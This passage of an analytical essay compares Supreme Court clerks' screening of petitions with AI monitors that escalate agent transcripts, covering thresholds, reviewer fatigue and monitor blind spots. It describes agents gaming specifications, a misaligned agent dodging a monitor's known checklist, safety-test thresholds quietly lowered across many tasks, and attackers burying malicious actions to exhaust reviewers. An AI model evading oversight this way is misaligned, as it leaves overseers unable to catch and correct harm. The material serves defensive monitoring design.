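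Some of the traditional cues made no detectable difference. Clerks were not significantly more likely to recommend review when a lower-court judge had dissented or the appeals court had reversed the trial court, although both features are on Watson's list. They were also not significantly more likely to recommend review of cases about civil rights, privacy or the First Amendment.

Raising a new legal question seems to have counted against a petition. Whenever a memo described the question as unique, meaning no authoritative Supreme Court precedent covered it, the clerk recommended denial. Blake and colleagues point out that this runs against Rule 10, which treats an unsettled question as a possible reason for review. They attribute the pattern to "percolation", the idea that the Court should wait until several lower courts have considered a problem. The clerk in the 1970s dispute over medical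 publishing reasoned this way.

The finding may be less dramatic than it sounds, because the study does not report how many petitions were in this category. Clerks made positive recommendations in only 7.7 percent of cases overall. At that rate, if the category held 20 petitions, clerks would recommend denying all of them about one time in five even if novelty made no difference. In a larger set of 1,135 petitions, the justices, unlike the clerks, responded positively to at least one that raised a unique question.

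If clerks count novelty against a petition, they can expect the question to come back in a later one. A missed AI incident may not recur, so a developer would do better to treat novelty as a reason to escalate.

The study has a second limitation that matters for anyone learning from a screener's records. Blake and colleagues took three of their variables (the split, the altered precedent and the unique question) from the clerk's own memo. If a clerk overlooked a split, the data record a petition without one, and the clerk's mistaken recommendation to deny looks like a correct application of the criteria.

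Taking cues from the memo can also exaggerate their effect. Blake and colleagues note that pool clerks write the memo mainly to justify their recommendation. A clerk who wants the Court to take a case therefore has a reason to emphasise the split, while one who wants the Court to turn it away may describe the same disagreement as minor. Some of the 27-fold difference may reflect how clerks argue for a decision they have already made.

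A check of whether new clerks were worse at recognising the features of a strong case found no significant change over the year. But the check used the same memos, so it could not detect a split that clerks miss as often in May as in August. To find those splits, someone would have to read the petitions and the lower courts' opinions without the memos. An AI developer who wants to know why a monitor flags some transcripts and not others faces the same problem. If the only description of each transcript comes from the monitor, anything the monitor missed will be missing from the analysis too.

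### Who presents the case

A screener can also consider who is presenting the case. In *The Revolving Door in Judicial Politics*, Liu and Kastellec (2022) examined whether the Supreme Court treated its former clerks differently when they filed petitions in the 2003 to 2015 Terms. Among the 9,632 paid petitions for which they knew the lawyer's background, the Court granted 18.3 percent of those by former clerks and 2.6 percent of the rest.

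Much of that gap could have other causes. Former clerks mostly come from the best law schools, and they filed all of the federal government's petitions in the data. Liu and Kastellec therefore matched lawyers who had attended the same law school and had practised for about as long, which also removed the government's petitions. This narrowed the gap, leaving rates of 15.7 percent for former clerks and 5.9 percent for the others.

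Briefs from outside groups follow a similar pattern. The Court granted 53.8 percent of paid petitions with a supporting brief by a former clerk, 28.9 percent of those with briefs by other lawyers, and 2.4 percent of those with no supporting brief. The first figure is based on only 78 petitions.

Liu and Kastellec offer three possible explanations. Former clerks may write more persuasive petitions because they have read hundreds of them. Current clerks may see a former clerk's name as a sign that a case deserves a closer look. Or former clerks may be good at choosing cases that the Court would have taken anyway. The data cannot separate these explanations, although some direct evidence supports the second. In earlier research that Liu and Kastellec cite, about nine in ten clerks admitted paying careful attention to outside briefs by renowned lawyers.

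There is also good evidence that former clerks end up in stronger cases. When neither side's lawyer had clerked at the Court and the respondent filed a brief against review, the Court granted 0.8 percent of petitions. When only the respondent's lawyer had clerked there, it granted 15.2 percent, probably because respondents hire former clerks when they fear that the Court will take the case. A famous lawyer's name can therefore help identify a strong case, but a clerk screening petitions who relies on it will give less attention to an equally good petition from an unknown lawyer.

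AI pipelines can also use such cues, including which team an account belongs to. Anthropic's staff relied on a team label when they read only a small sample of the flagged conversations from contract red-teamers. The label was a sensible guide, but it was better evidence of a person's job than of what that person was doing.

### Known and unfamiliar misbehaviour in AI monitors

A monitor gets its criteria from its instructions, its training, or both. A developer might tell it to flag an agent that disables logging, copies a password, or rewrites a test so that faulty code passes. A list like this works well for known kinds of harm that show up in a single action. It works much less well for an agent that finds a new way to cheat, or one that talks a user into a bad decision over fifty messages, none alarming on its own.

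Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested how well monitors handle obvious and less obvious misbehaviour. Their benchmark has 3,010 examples, half of them harmful. Each harmful answer has a harmless partner that responds to the same task, so a monitor cannot do well just by noticing that a topic is sensitive. The examples fall into three categories:

- **Safety and permission violations** are the most explicit. For instance, a model helps with a dangerous request or writes insecure code.
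- **Sycophancy and bias** covers answers that a hint has distorted. A user might say "I'm certain that the answer is D", and the model gives up a correct answer to agree. The researchers kept an example only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint.
- **Specification gaming** means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. In one type of example, the model learns that the system will trust its own report on whether the tests passed.

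The researchers ran 22 models as monitors and published detailed results for four. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of misbehaviour the monitor missed, and the second is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged.

| Monitor | Safety and permission violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
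| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |

Three of the four monitors missed far more of the implicit misbehaviour than of the explicit kind, while GPT-4o-mini did the opposite.

The miss rates alone are misleading, though, because a monitor can miss less simply by flagging more. Gemini flagged 94 percent of the explicit violations and 40 percent of their harmless partners, a difference of 54 percentage points. For sycophancy the figures were 76 and 18 percent, a difference of 58 points. Gemini therefore separated sycophantic answers from their harmless partners about as well as it did explicit violations, but it flagged both less often. It was worse at separating out specification gaming, flagging 79 percent of the cases and 55 percent of their harmless partners, a difference of only 24 points.

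DeepSeek and Qwen show a similar pattern. With monitors like these, a developer could catch more sycophancy by telling the monitor to flag it more readily, but this would also produce more false alarms. For specification gaming, where false alarms are already very common, the developer needs a monitor that can better distinguish real cases from false alarms.

All four are inexpensive models that newer ones have overtaken, so the absolute figures are out of date. The benchmark also differs from real traffic, in which misbehaviour is rare and a session may run for hours. The differences between categories are more likely than the absolute figures to hold for current monitors and real traffic, but confirming this would require testing a current monitor.

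Yang and colleagues also asked the monitors to quote evidence for each flag. Across the 22 models, this reduced missed safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. It did little for sycophancy, probably because sycophancy distorts a whole answer and no single sentence proves it. A developer who requires a quotable passage for every escalation will make reviewers' work easier, but will also favour harms that a single passage can show.

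### What training on a list does

The same study also covers training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise known misbehaviour. Training it on insecure code cut its miss rate on that category from 59 percent to zero and its false alarms from 29 to 3 percent.

But the trained model missed 86 percent of specification gaming in code, up from 49 percent before training. It also flagged only 6 percent of harmless answers there, down from 35 percent, so it had become less likely to flag anything that did not resemble its training examples. A model twice the size showed the same pattern. When trained on all the available examples, which included no specification gaming, the smaller model still missed 70 percent of gaming in code.

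A team that tested the new monitor only on insecure code would see an improvement and might replace the old one. Running the specialised monitor alongside a general one and escalating whatever either flags would be safer, because the pair can't miss more than the general monitor does alone. However, the general monitor's false alarms about insecure code would return unless the developer excluded that category from its checks.

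### Starting from the effects on users

Another approach is to look for signs that something went wrong before examining what the model did. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. AI judges search past conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for places where the user's mood got worse. They then assess whether anything ChatGPT did could explain the change, and group similar cases together. This method doesn't require anyone to specify in advance which kinds of misbehaviour to look for.

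A user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete some data, and the request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The code worked as designed, so a monitor checking it as it was written might well have passed it. The problem became clear only when the user complained that all the data had gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to do more instead of taking the obvious next step. One such offer is harmless, but the repetition annoyed the user enough that they objected.

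Sheahan reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. The method also rediscovered known differences between models from conversations alone, such as complaints that GPT-5 seemed less warm than GPT-4o. This is a good sign, although known problems are easier to find than new ones.

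A worsening mood is a useful clue if violations are twice as likely in conversations that show one, but a search that relies on this clue will miss most violations if such conversations are uncommon. If one conversation in ten shows a worsening mood, for example, the group that the judges examine would contain only about 18 percent of all violations.

The omissions would also follow a pattern, because users who enjoy flattery give no sign that anything is wrong, and people harmed outside the conversation cannot give one. Two of Sheahan's examples come close to this. In one, ChatGPT helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, and in the other it polished a request for a gift card that may have been part of a scam. The judges found both because the user was upset. Sheahan calls the second a "fortunate catch", and the judges would probably have missed a calmer scammer.

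Many agents work for hours with no user whose mood could signal trouble, so a developer would need other signs. It could start by looking for work that an engineer later reversed, files restored from a backup, or computing jobs that ended unexpectedly. Checking for jobs that ended unexpectedly would have led straight to the accidental deletions that Anthropic's filter discarded, but it would not expose an agent that quietly copied a file, because nothing would break.

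### Harm spread across many transcripts

Sometimes no single transcript contains enough to justify a flag. An agent might lower the pass mark of a safety test by 1 percent in each of forty tasks, giving a plausible reason every time. By the end, the pass mark would be about two-thirds of its original level. A reviewer who opened any one transcript would see a small adjustment and close the case.

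Hierarchical summarisation can find this kind of harm. A model writes a short summary of each transcript, then summarises those summaries in groups, and repeats this until the result is short enough for a person to read. In the example, a second-level summary might show that the agent had changed the same test in forty separate tasks. The recursive summaries in Anthropic's pipeline are a version of this method.

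Hierarchical summarisation works only if the first summary keeps the important details. If the model that summarises each task leaves out a 1 percent change as trivial, the next level cannot add up such changes. A developer can reduce this risk by telling the summariser to always record certain things, such as changes to tests, permissions and logs, however small. Those instructions are themselves a list of criteria, so the developer still has to guess what will matter. The threshold for recording a change is lower, though, because the change has to be relevant but need not be suspicious.

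The order of the stages is just as important. In Anthropic's February pipeline, the summariser received only flags that had passed the filter, which saves money and gives the researcher less to read. But if each of the forty changes looks harmless, the monitor will flag few or none of them, and the pattern will never reach the summariser. To catch harm that appears only when changes are combined, the summariser has to read unflagged transcripts.

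### How far to rely on a fixed list

Although a list can fail in many ways, fixed criteria have advantages over asking the monitor to use its judgement. Two reviewers can easily agree on whether an agent disabled its logging, but may well disagree on whether its behaviour was "concerning". A developer can also write a seeded test case for each item on the list and measure how often the monitor catches it, but nobody can write a representative set of tests for problems nobody has imagined. Applying fixed criteria also takes few resources, as the small model trained on insecure code showed.

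Clear criteria can also restrain a screener's own preferences. Blake and colleagues expected clerks who were ideologically distant from the lower-court judge to recommend review more often, but found no significant effect. They suggest that cues such as a circuit split often leave little room for a clerk's ideology to affect the recommendation. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect, but the reasoning is plausible, because a clerk who recommends denying a petition despite an obvious split has to explain why to seven chambers.

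A fixed list becomes less reliable once the people or agents under review know what is on it. Lawyers can read Rule 10 and have an incentive to claim a split among lower courts, so clerks have to spend time checking whether the split is real. A misaligned agent has the opposite incentive, to avoid review. If it learns that the monitor looks for disabled logging, it can leave the logging on and do harm in a way that the logs don't record, which can leave reviewers with nothing to check.

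The Court's experience suggests that adding an instruction to flag anything else that seems worrying to the list of criteria may achieve little. Rule 10 already leaves the justices free to consider other reasons and includes unsettled questions as a reason, yet the clerks in Blake and colleagues' sample never gave a positive recommendation to a petition they described as unique. There may have been few such petitions, but busy screeners may well pay most attention to the cues they can check quickly.

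A developer can more reliably get unfamiliar cases reviewed by reserving some of the reviewers' time for them. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week, as Anthropic's did in April, could reserve ten of those places for cases that no listed criterion had selected. It could find these cases through signs of damage, patterns in the summaries, or a general monitor's open-ended search. If 2 percent of the reserved transcripts showed a new kind of problem, the team would have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one within ten weeks.

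Reserving ten places means the team reads ten fewer transcripts from the main queue each week, and some of those might be serious. If the main queue contains many real incidents that nobody has time to open, the team should probably reserve fewer places. If it is mostly false alarms, the team loses little by reserving ten. Whenever a transcript in a reserved place reveals a new problem, the team can write a criterion and a seeded test case for it, so that the monitor checks for it from then on.

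## Setting the threshold, and why screeners drift towards not escalating

Besides criteria, a screener needs a threshold for how likely a real problem has to be before the case goes to a person. Suppose an agent has disabled a logging tool, and the monitor estimates a 5 percent chance that the agent was hiding something. Whether that is enough to escalate can depend on whether one considers the consequences for the overseer, the review budget or the screener.

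### The overseer's threshold

An overseer who bears the cost of both the reviews and the damage should compare the two. Let *c* be the cost of a review, *L* the loss from a real problem that nobody catches, and *r* the chance that a review prevents that loss. If a case has probability *p* of being real, leaving it unread costs *pL* on average. Reading it costs *c* plus the loss that the review fails to prevent, *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Reading is cheaper when

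p > c / (r × L)

If a review costs $50 and has an even chance of preventing a $10,000 loss, the threshold is 1 percent.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for an AI model that must either act on its own answer or ask a person, who is assumed to be always right. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, the model should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 25 percent. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) treats a review as about 0.64 times as bad as an error, which implies a threshold of 64 percent. That threshold may be sensible for a forum comment, but it would be reckless for an agent that can alter a company's safety tests.

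The threshold for escalating should be higher when the reviewer is unreliable, because each review prevents less harm. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior AI agent that can pass its task to a senior one. If passing the task on is 5 percent as bad as an error, and the senior agent is always right, the junior should pass it on when its chance of error exceeds 5 percent. If the senior is right only 90 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 15 percent, partly because the senior will sometimes spoil a correct answer. A human reviewer does similar damage by halting harmless work.

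### The budget's threshold

A team that can read 50 cases a week may skip this calculation and read the 50 most suspicious. Its threshold is then the probability that the fiftieth case is real. This threshold rises in a busy week and falls in a quiet one, even though a case with a 5 percent chance of being real is equally dangerous in both.

Suppose a week's 10,000 transcripts include 20 with a 70 percent chance each of being a real problem, 80 with a 20 percent chance and 400 with a 2 percent chance. The other 9,500 have a 0.02 percent chance each. On average, 40 of the 10,000 are real problems. An overseer who wants people to read every transcript with at least a 1 percent chance would send them 500, which would contain about 38 of the 40. A team that can read only 50 reads the top 20 and 30 of the next 80, and finds about 20 real problems.

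Reading the remaining 450 would cost $22,500 and prevent about $90,000 of losses, at $5,000 per real case. The team is therefore too small, but it can't tell this from its ranked list alone, so it also needs the overseer's calculation.

The ranking should also account for the stakes. A 30 percent chance that an agent wasted an hour of computing time matters less than a 3 percent chance that it copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Ranking cases by probability times preventable loss would put them in the right order.

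### The screener's own threshold

A screener usually neither pays for the review nor suffers the loss, and responds instead to blame. Let *a* be the penalty for a false alarm, *b* the penalty for a miss that somebody discovers, and *d* the chance that a miss is discovered. Escalating a case costs the screener *a*(1 − *p*) on average, and keeping it back costs *dbp*. The screener does better by escalating when

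p > a / (a + d × b)

If the penalty for a discovered miss is ten times the penalty for a false alarm (*a* = 1, *b* = 10), the threshold depends on the chance of discovery as follows.

| Chance that a miss is discovered | Screener's threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 91% |

Reviewers notice nearly all false alarms, because they open the case and find nothing wrong, but they never learn of most misses. A screener can therefore come to require near-certainty before escalating just by responding to the complaints that arrive, without being lazy or ill-intentioned.

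The next table applies all three thresholds to the same 10,000 transcripts.

| Rule | Threshold | Transcripts escalated | Real cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's | 1% | 500 | 38 |
| Budget of 50 places | 20% (30 of the 80 tied cases) | 50 | 20 |
| Screener's, if every miss is discovered | 9% | 100 | 30 |
| Screener's, if 1 miss in 20 is discovered | 67% | 20 | 14 |

In the last row, the screener leaves 30 of the team's 50 places empty. Reviewers with time to spare may think little is going wrong, but the places are empty because of the screener's threshold.

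A harsher penalty could offset the low chance of discovery. If only one miss in twenty is discovered, *b* would have to be 200 times *a* to bring the threshold back to 9 percent. Discovering more misses would also lower the threshold, and it would give the developer examples to learn from.

### Why clerks play safe

Pool clerks have similar incentives. Justices look harder at a recommendation to grant than at one to deny, and a bad recommendation to grant can embarrass the whole Court. Sometimes the Court takes a case, finds an obstacle to deciding it, and dismisses it as "improvidently granted", which clerks call a DIG.

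ABA Journal's *Clerks Avoid Getting Their DIGs In* describes a 2001 affirmative-action case that the Court dismissed after full briefing and argument because the petitioner had failed to challenge a crucial part of the ruling below. Anup Malani, a clerk at the time, assumed that whoever had written the pool memo was embarrassed. However, when a clerk mistakenly recommends denying a petition and the Court denies it, the mistake usually goes unnoticed.

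Justice Stevens, who stayed out of the pool, thought clerks understood this. Blake and colleagues quote him as saying, "The risk-averse thing to do is to recommend not to take a case." He believed this caution helped explain why the Court was hearing fewer cases. Such caution would also fit the finding by David Stras, a law professor and former clerk, that the pool recommends fewer grants than the Court makes.

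Several former clerks told the ABA Journal much the same, and one recalled colleagues who took pride in never having recommended review. Malani added that finding a technical reason to deny a petition made a clerk look like a real lawyer. But few of those interviewed could remember who had written the memo behind any DIG, and none thought a DIG would damage a clerk's career. The penalty may have been mostly imagined, but fear of it would be enough to affect clerks' recommendations.

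### The first conference after the summer

New clerks should feel this pressure most, because they have no reputation yet and don't know what the justices want. They arrive in July, get a few days of training from the clerks they replace, and start on the petitions that accumulate over the summer. The justices consider those petitions together in late September, at the "long conference".

Blake and colleagues report that in the 2008 to 2012 Terms, the Court granted 0.59 percent of the roughly 1,850 petitions at an average long conference, compared with 1.1 percent of the roughly 5,950 it considered during the rest of the term.

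To find out whether clerks were part of the reason, they took their sample of 2,000 petitions from the 1987 to 1993 Terms and kept the 1,179 that came from the regional federal appeals courts or the one for the District of Columbia. The main comparison used 1,133 of these, including 204 from long conferences.

The comparison used nearest-neighbour matching, which pairs each long-conference petition with petitions from other times of year that have similar recorded features, such as a circuit split or an outside brief. It also pairs each petition from other times of year with similar long-conference petitions. Comparing the clerks' recommendations within these matches is meant to estimate how clerks would have treated the same petition at a different time of year.

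Clerks made 2.8 fewer positive recommendations per 100 petitions for the long conference, a drop equal to 36 percent of the overall rate of 7.7 per 100.

The study's other headline figure, that summer petitions had a 16 percent worse chance with the Court, is also relative. Clerks had recommended denying 189 of the 204 long-conference petitions. Without the drop, about five of the 189 would have received a positive recommendation. A second matching analysis estimated that a positive recommendation raised the chance of success by 71 percentage points, so the justices would have granted 3.7 more petitions on top of the 24 they did grant. That is an increase of 15.5 percent. In percentage points, the success rate would have risen from 11.8 to 13.6. (These rates are far above the Court's usual ones because the study left out unpaid petitions and counted any positive action as a grant.)

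These figures are less certain than they appear. Given the standard error, the drop could be from 0.3 to 5.3 recommendations per 100. Even if the 71-point estimate is exact, that range implies between 1 and 30 percent more grants.

The rates also hardly differ before matching. Clerks made positive recommendations on 15 of the 204 long-conference petitions (7.4 percent) and on about 7.8 percent of the others. Nearly all of the effect therefore depends on the long-conference petitions having recorded features that made them look stronger, and some of those features came from the clerks' own memos. If new clerks were quicker to describe a disagreement between courts as a split, matching would make them look cautious when they were not. The recorded features did not change significantly over the year, which is some evidence against this.

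The result also depends on how one codes the recommendations. When Blake and colleagues ranked them from denial to grant, instead of treating all positive ones alike, the effect of the long conference was close to zero and not statistically significant.

### Other explanations for the low grant rate

Margaret and Richard Cordray, who studied the Court's calendar, had predicted the opposite, that inexperienced clerks would recommend too many grants. Most clerks come from appeals courts, whose job is to correct errors, and need time to learn that the Supreme Court leaves many errors alone. One former clerk told the political scientist H.W. Perry that "at first you think everything is interesting and certworthy". Blake and colleagues concede that theory alone could not settle the matter. Their estimate suggests that caution outweighed enthusiasm, though some clerks may still have been too eager.

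The Cordrays attributed the low grant rate to the "numbing effect" they thought the mass of petitions had on the justices. If they were right, the justices would presumably have accepted the clerks' denials with less scrutiny than usual. But in the 1987 to 1993 sample, the justices were slightly more likely to overrule a denial at the long conference than at other times, so they seem to have partly corrected for their new clerks. Clerks made only 15 positive recommendations, so at least 9 of the 24 successful petitions succeeded against a clerk's advice.

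SCOTUSblog reports two more theories. Justices may not want to fill their calendar before they see what the rest of the term brings, and experienced lawyers may try to have their petitions considered at another conference. Vladeck, a law professor, notes in his newsletter *46. The Long Conference* that such avoidance can sustain itself, since each strong petition kept out of the long conference lowers its grant rate further. This avoidance probably matters more now than in the years of the sample, when specialist Supreme Court lawyers had less influence.

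Even taken at face value, the clerks' caution would explain only part of the gap. It lowers the number of grants by about 13 percent, but the grant rate at the long conference in the 2008 to 2012 Terms was 46 percent lower than in the rest of the term. The rate was still low in 2021, when the justices considered 1,296 new petitions at the long conference and initially granted four, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Not much news for media law*.

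### How a model could acquire the same caution

An AI monitor has no reputation to protect, so the clerks' worry about what seven chambers will think of them cannot explain any reluctance it shows to escalate. If a monitor drifts in the same direction, the cause must be its training signals or the people who tune it. For example, a developer might train it on reviewers' verdicts. This would penalise it for false alarms but not for misses, because reviewers never see the misses. Staff who adjust its instructions by hand would also hear mostly about false alarms.

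A missed incident can stay hidden for months, as one did at Anthropic. After the company disclosed three break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests, it found a fourth, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It came across the relevant transcripts only in August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator. Until then, the January incident could not have prompted anyone to make a monitor more sensitive. The discovery led Anthropic to widen its search from about 141,000 test runs to roughly 481 million transcripts.

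There is good evidence that training can set a model's threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano, both from OpenAI. Two Qwen models differed by 25 points. Neither size nor architecture predicted a model's threshold.

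The researchers then told one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. This raised its share of correct decisions about whether to escalate only from 62 to 64 percent. Also letting it reason at length raised the share to 79 percent. Training it on worked examples of how to weigh errors against escalations made its decisions almost perfect, even on a kind of task it had not trained on.

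That training used the right penalties for errors. Labels that penalised only visible false alarms would presumably teach a different threshold just as effectively, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju didn't test this. Their results are also evidence that models don't generally tend to keep cases back, since half of the eight models were inclined to escalate even when they were 90 percent accurate.

Whether a newly deployed monitor will escalate too often or too rarely is therefore hard to predict. A developer that replaces a monitor with a newer model could change the threshold substantially without editing the instructions, so it should run both models on the same cases first. Early tuning is more likely to push a new monitor towards escalating less, because its early feedback will consist mostly of false alarms. New clerks differ in this respect. They start getting regular feedback after the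 long conference, and in one version of Blake and colleagues' model their positive recommendations rise fastest in the first months.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives figures for a change of this kind. Instead of asking the user to approve each action by the company's coding agent, a classifier blocks the dangerous ones. Its first stage is quick and errs towards blocking, and its second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged, to remove false alarms.

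| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases in which the agent overstepped) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 constructed attempts to leak data) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 21 but roughly tripled the misses on the constructed attempts. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm a missed one does compared with a needless block. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, the second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. It is then worthwhile if a missed dangerous action does less harm than about 780 needless blocks.

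Anthropic made this choice deliberately, and measured and disclosed it. It shows that tuning against false alarms can raise the threshold, though it is not an example of gradual drift. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic tried to correct this with new instructions, but found none that did more good than harm.

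### Tired reviewers

Pressure to cut false alarms often comes from the people who have to read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed an agent's commands while working on coding tasks. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

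The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for its classifier. The testers also saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, whereas a filter gives specialist reviewers a much higher share of dangerous cases. The 5 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how a trained reviewer would do. The decline within a session is more relevant, because repetition probably makes trained reviewers less attentive too.

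Real users behave similarly. They approve 97 percent of such requests, though most are presumably harmless. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Users pay more attention to requests to approve a whole plan, and reject 39 percent of those.

Fatigue also changes the overseer's threshold. If a review costs $50 and a missed problem costs $10,000, the threshold should be about 3 percent when the reviewer catches 17 percent of problems, and 10 percent when the reviewer catches only 5 percent. Each additional case can also make the reviewer worse at judging the next, an effect the simple formula leaves out.

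*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect with 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case until its reliability reaches 20 percent. When the system escalated everything, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42 percent when it escalated only 64 percent of all actions.

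An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the system escalated 88 percent of the harmless actions, the tired reviewer approved the malicious one 40 percent of the time. At an escalation rate of 26 percent, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

Turan says these results follow from the assumed pattern of fatigue, not from a human study. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is generous given that Anthropic's testers started at 17 percent. It gives a developer a reason to keep routine cases out of the queue, but the developer would have to measure its own reviewers to learn how many to remove.

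### Queues that outgrow their reviewers

Even alert reviewers fall behind if the work grows faster than the staff. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates how soon this happens when the load grows by a fixed percentage each year. If the number of reviewers stays the same, the time until they are overloaded is

years = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

where *s* is today's review capacity divided by today's load, *g* is the yearly growth rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. At 30 percent growth, a team with twice the capacity it needs is overloaded in 2.6 years. Doubling the team again buys only another 2.6 years.

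Naito is concerned with institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. An AI developer has more control because it decides how many agents to run. It can keep the number of agents from growing faster than its capacity to review their work, but it would lose some of the speed it wanted from them.

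Research Naito cites found that when promotions reduced the hours patent examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Granting is the easiest choice for an examiner, as denial is for a clerk and dismissal is for someone reading flags.

An overloaded team may not notice that it is missing more problems. Suppose 10 real problems arise each month and reviewers catch 8. A year later 20 arise each month, and the hurried reviewers catch 40 percent, which is again 8. The monthly report looks the same, but the number of misses has risen from 2 to 12. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails.

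In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to review work, or widen it by producing more to review while researchers lose touch with the details. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time. A developer could compare the hours its staff spend on review with the growth in its agents' output.

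### When dismissals become training data

Overloaded reviewers also look for ways to stop the flags. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveys research on the teams that watch company networks for intruders. It describes analysts who write blanket rules to suppress certain alerts or skim for those marked severe. Both habits leave blind spots that a skilled attacker can use.

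A filter trained on reviewers' verdicts could learn such a rule without anyone writing it. Suppose a monitor raises 100 flags about disabled logging, and 5 are real. Tired reviewers wrongly dismiss 3 of the 5, so the recorded rate of real problems is 2 percent. If the filter drops any category below 3 percent, it will drop this one, although the true rate is 5 percent. Nobody will then read flags about disabled logging, so no new verdicts can correct the estimate.

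Parts of this sequence have happened at Anthropic. By spring 2026, the company was creating training tasks for its models faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide on each task that the automated checks flagged, and flaws began to appear faster than staff could handle them. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During that time, it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems. Reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and by the end of August the company was tightening its criteria for dismissal.

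Anthropic does not report training a filter on those dismissals, so the last step is a risk with no documented example. Showing drift directly would require tracking one monitor's threshold through months of retuning, which none of these sources does. A developer can have a second person reread a sample of dismissed flags before any of them become training data. It can also use the filter only to estimate how likely a problem is, and set the cut-off separately, based on the cost of a review and the loss it would prevent.

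## Handling a screener with preferences of its own

A screener with preferences holds back cases whose consequences go against its preferences but may pass on the rest quite reliably, whereas a cautious screener holds back too many cases of every kind. "Preference" here means only a consistent lean in what the screener escalates. A clerk's lean might come from politics and a monitor's from its training, whether or not the model has desires.

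### Decisions that nobody takes

Political scientists used to study power mostly by asking who got their way in government decisions. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that such studies miss a second face of power, a group's ability to keep a question from coming up for decision.

Screening out a case preserves the status quo. When the Supreme Court declines to review a ruling, the ruling stays in force. Similarly, when a monitor passes over a transcript, the agent keeps running with the same instructions and permissions. Whoever controls screening can therefore keep things as they are without winning a vote, and the people who would have voted may never learn about the case.

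*Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of Bachrach and Baratz, objects that their idea mixes covert control with a more general "mobilization of bias". In covert control, someone deliberately suppresses an issue, as when a clerk buries a petition for political reasons. The general bias comes from habits and procedures that favour some issues over others without anyone having to act. The missing bioweapon classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms look like a case of general bias, since a misapplied setting switched them off and nobody seems to have wanted that.

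### Why a screener keeps the gate shut

In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast (1987) try to explain why committees have so much influence over bills in the US Congress. They cite Denzau and Mackay (1983) for the point that a committee may prefer to send no bill to the full chamber, because other members can amend a bill into something the committee likes less than the existing law.

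The simplest version of the model puts all possible outcomes on a line, and everyone wants the outcome to be as close as possible to their own ideal point. Suppose the line measures how freely the police may search cars, with higher numbers meaning more freedom. The screener is a clerk whose ideal is 0, the decision-maker is a Court whose ideal is 1, and a lower court has set the rule at −0.5.

If the Court takes the case, it will move the rule to 1, which is 1 away from the clerk's ideal. The present rule is only 0.5 away, so the clerk blocks the case, even though the present rule is stricter on the police than the clerk would like. Hearing the case would have moved the rule 1.5 closer to the Court's ideal.

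The next table repeats the comparison for other starting points.

| Lower court's rule | Clerk's distance if shut | Clerk's distance if open | Clerk's choice | Court's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
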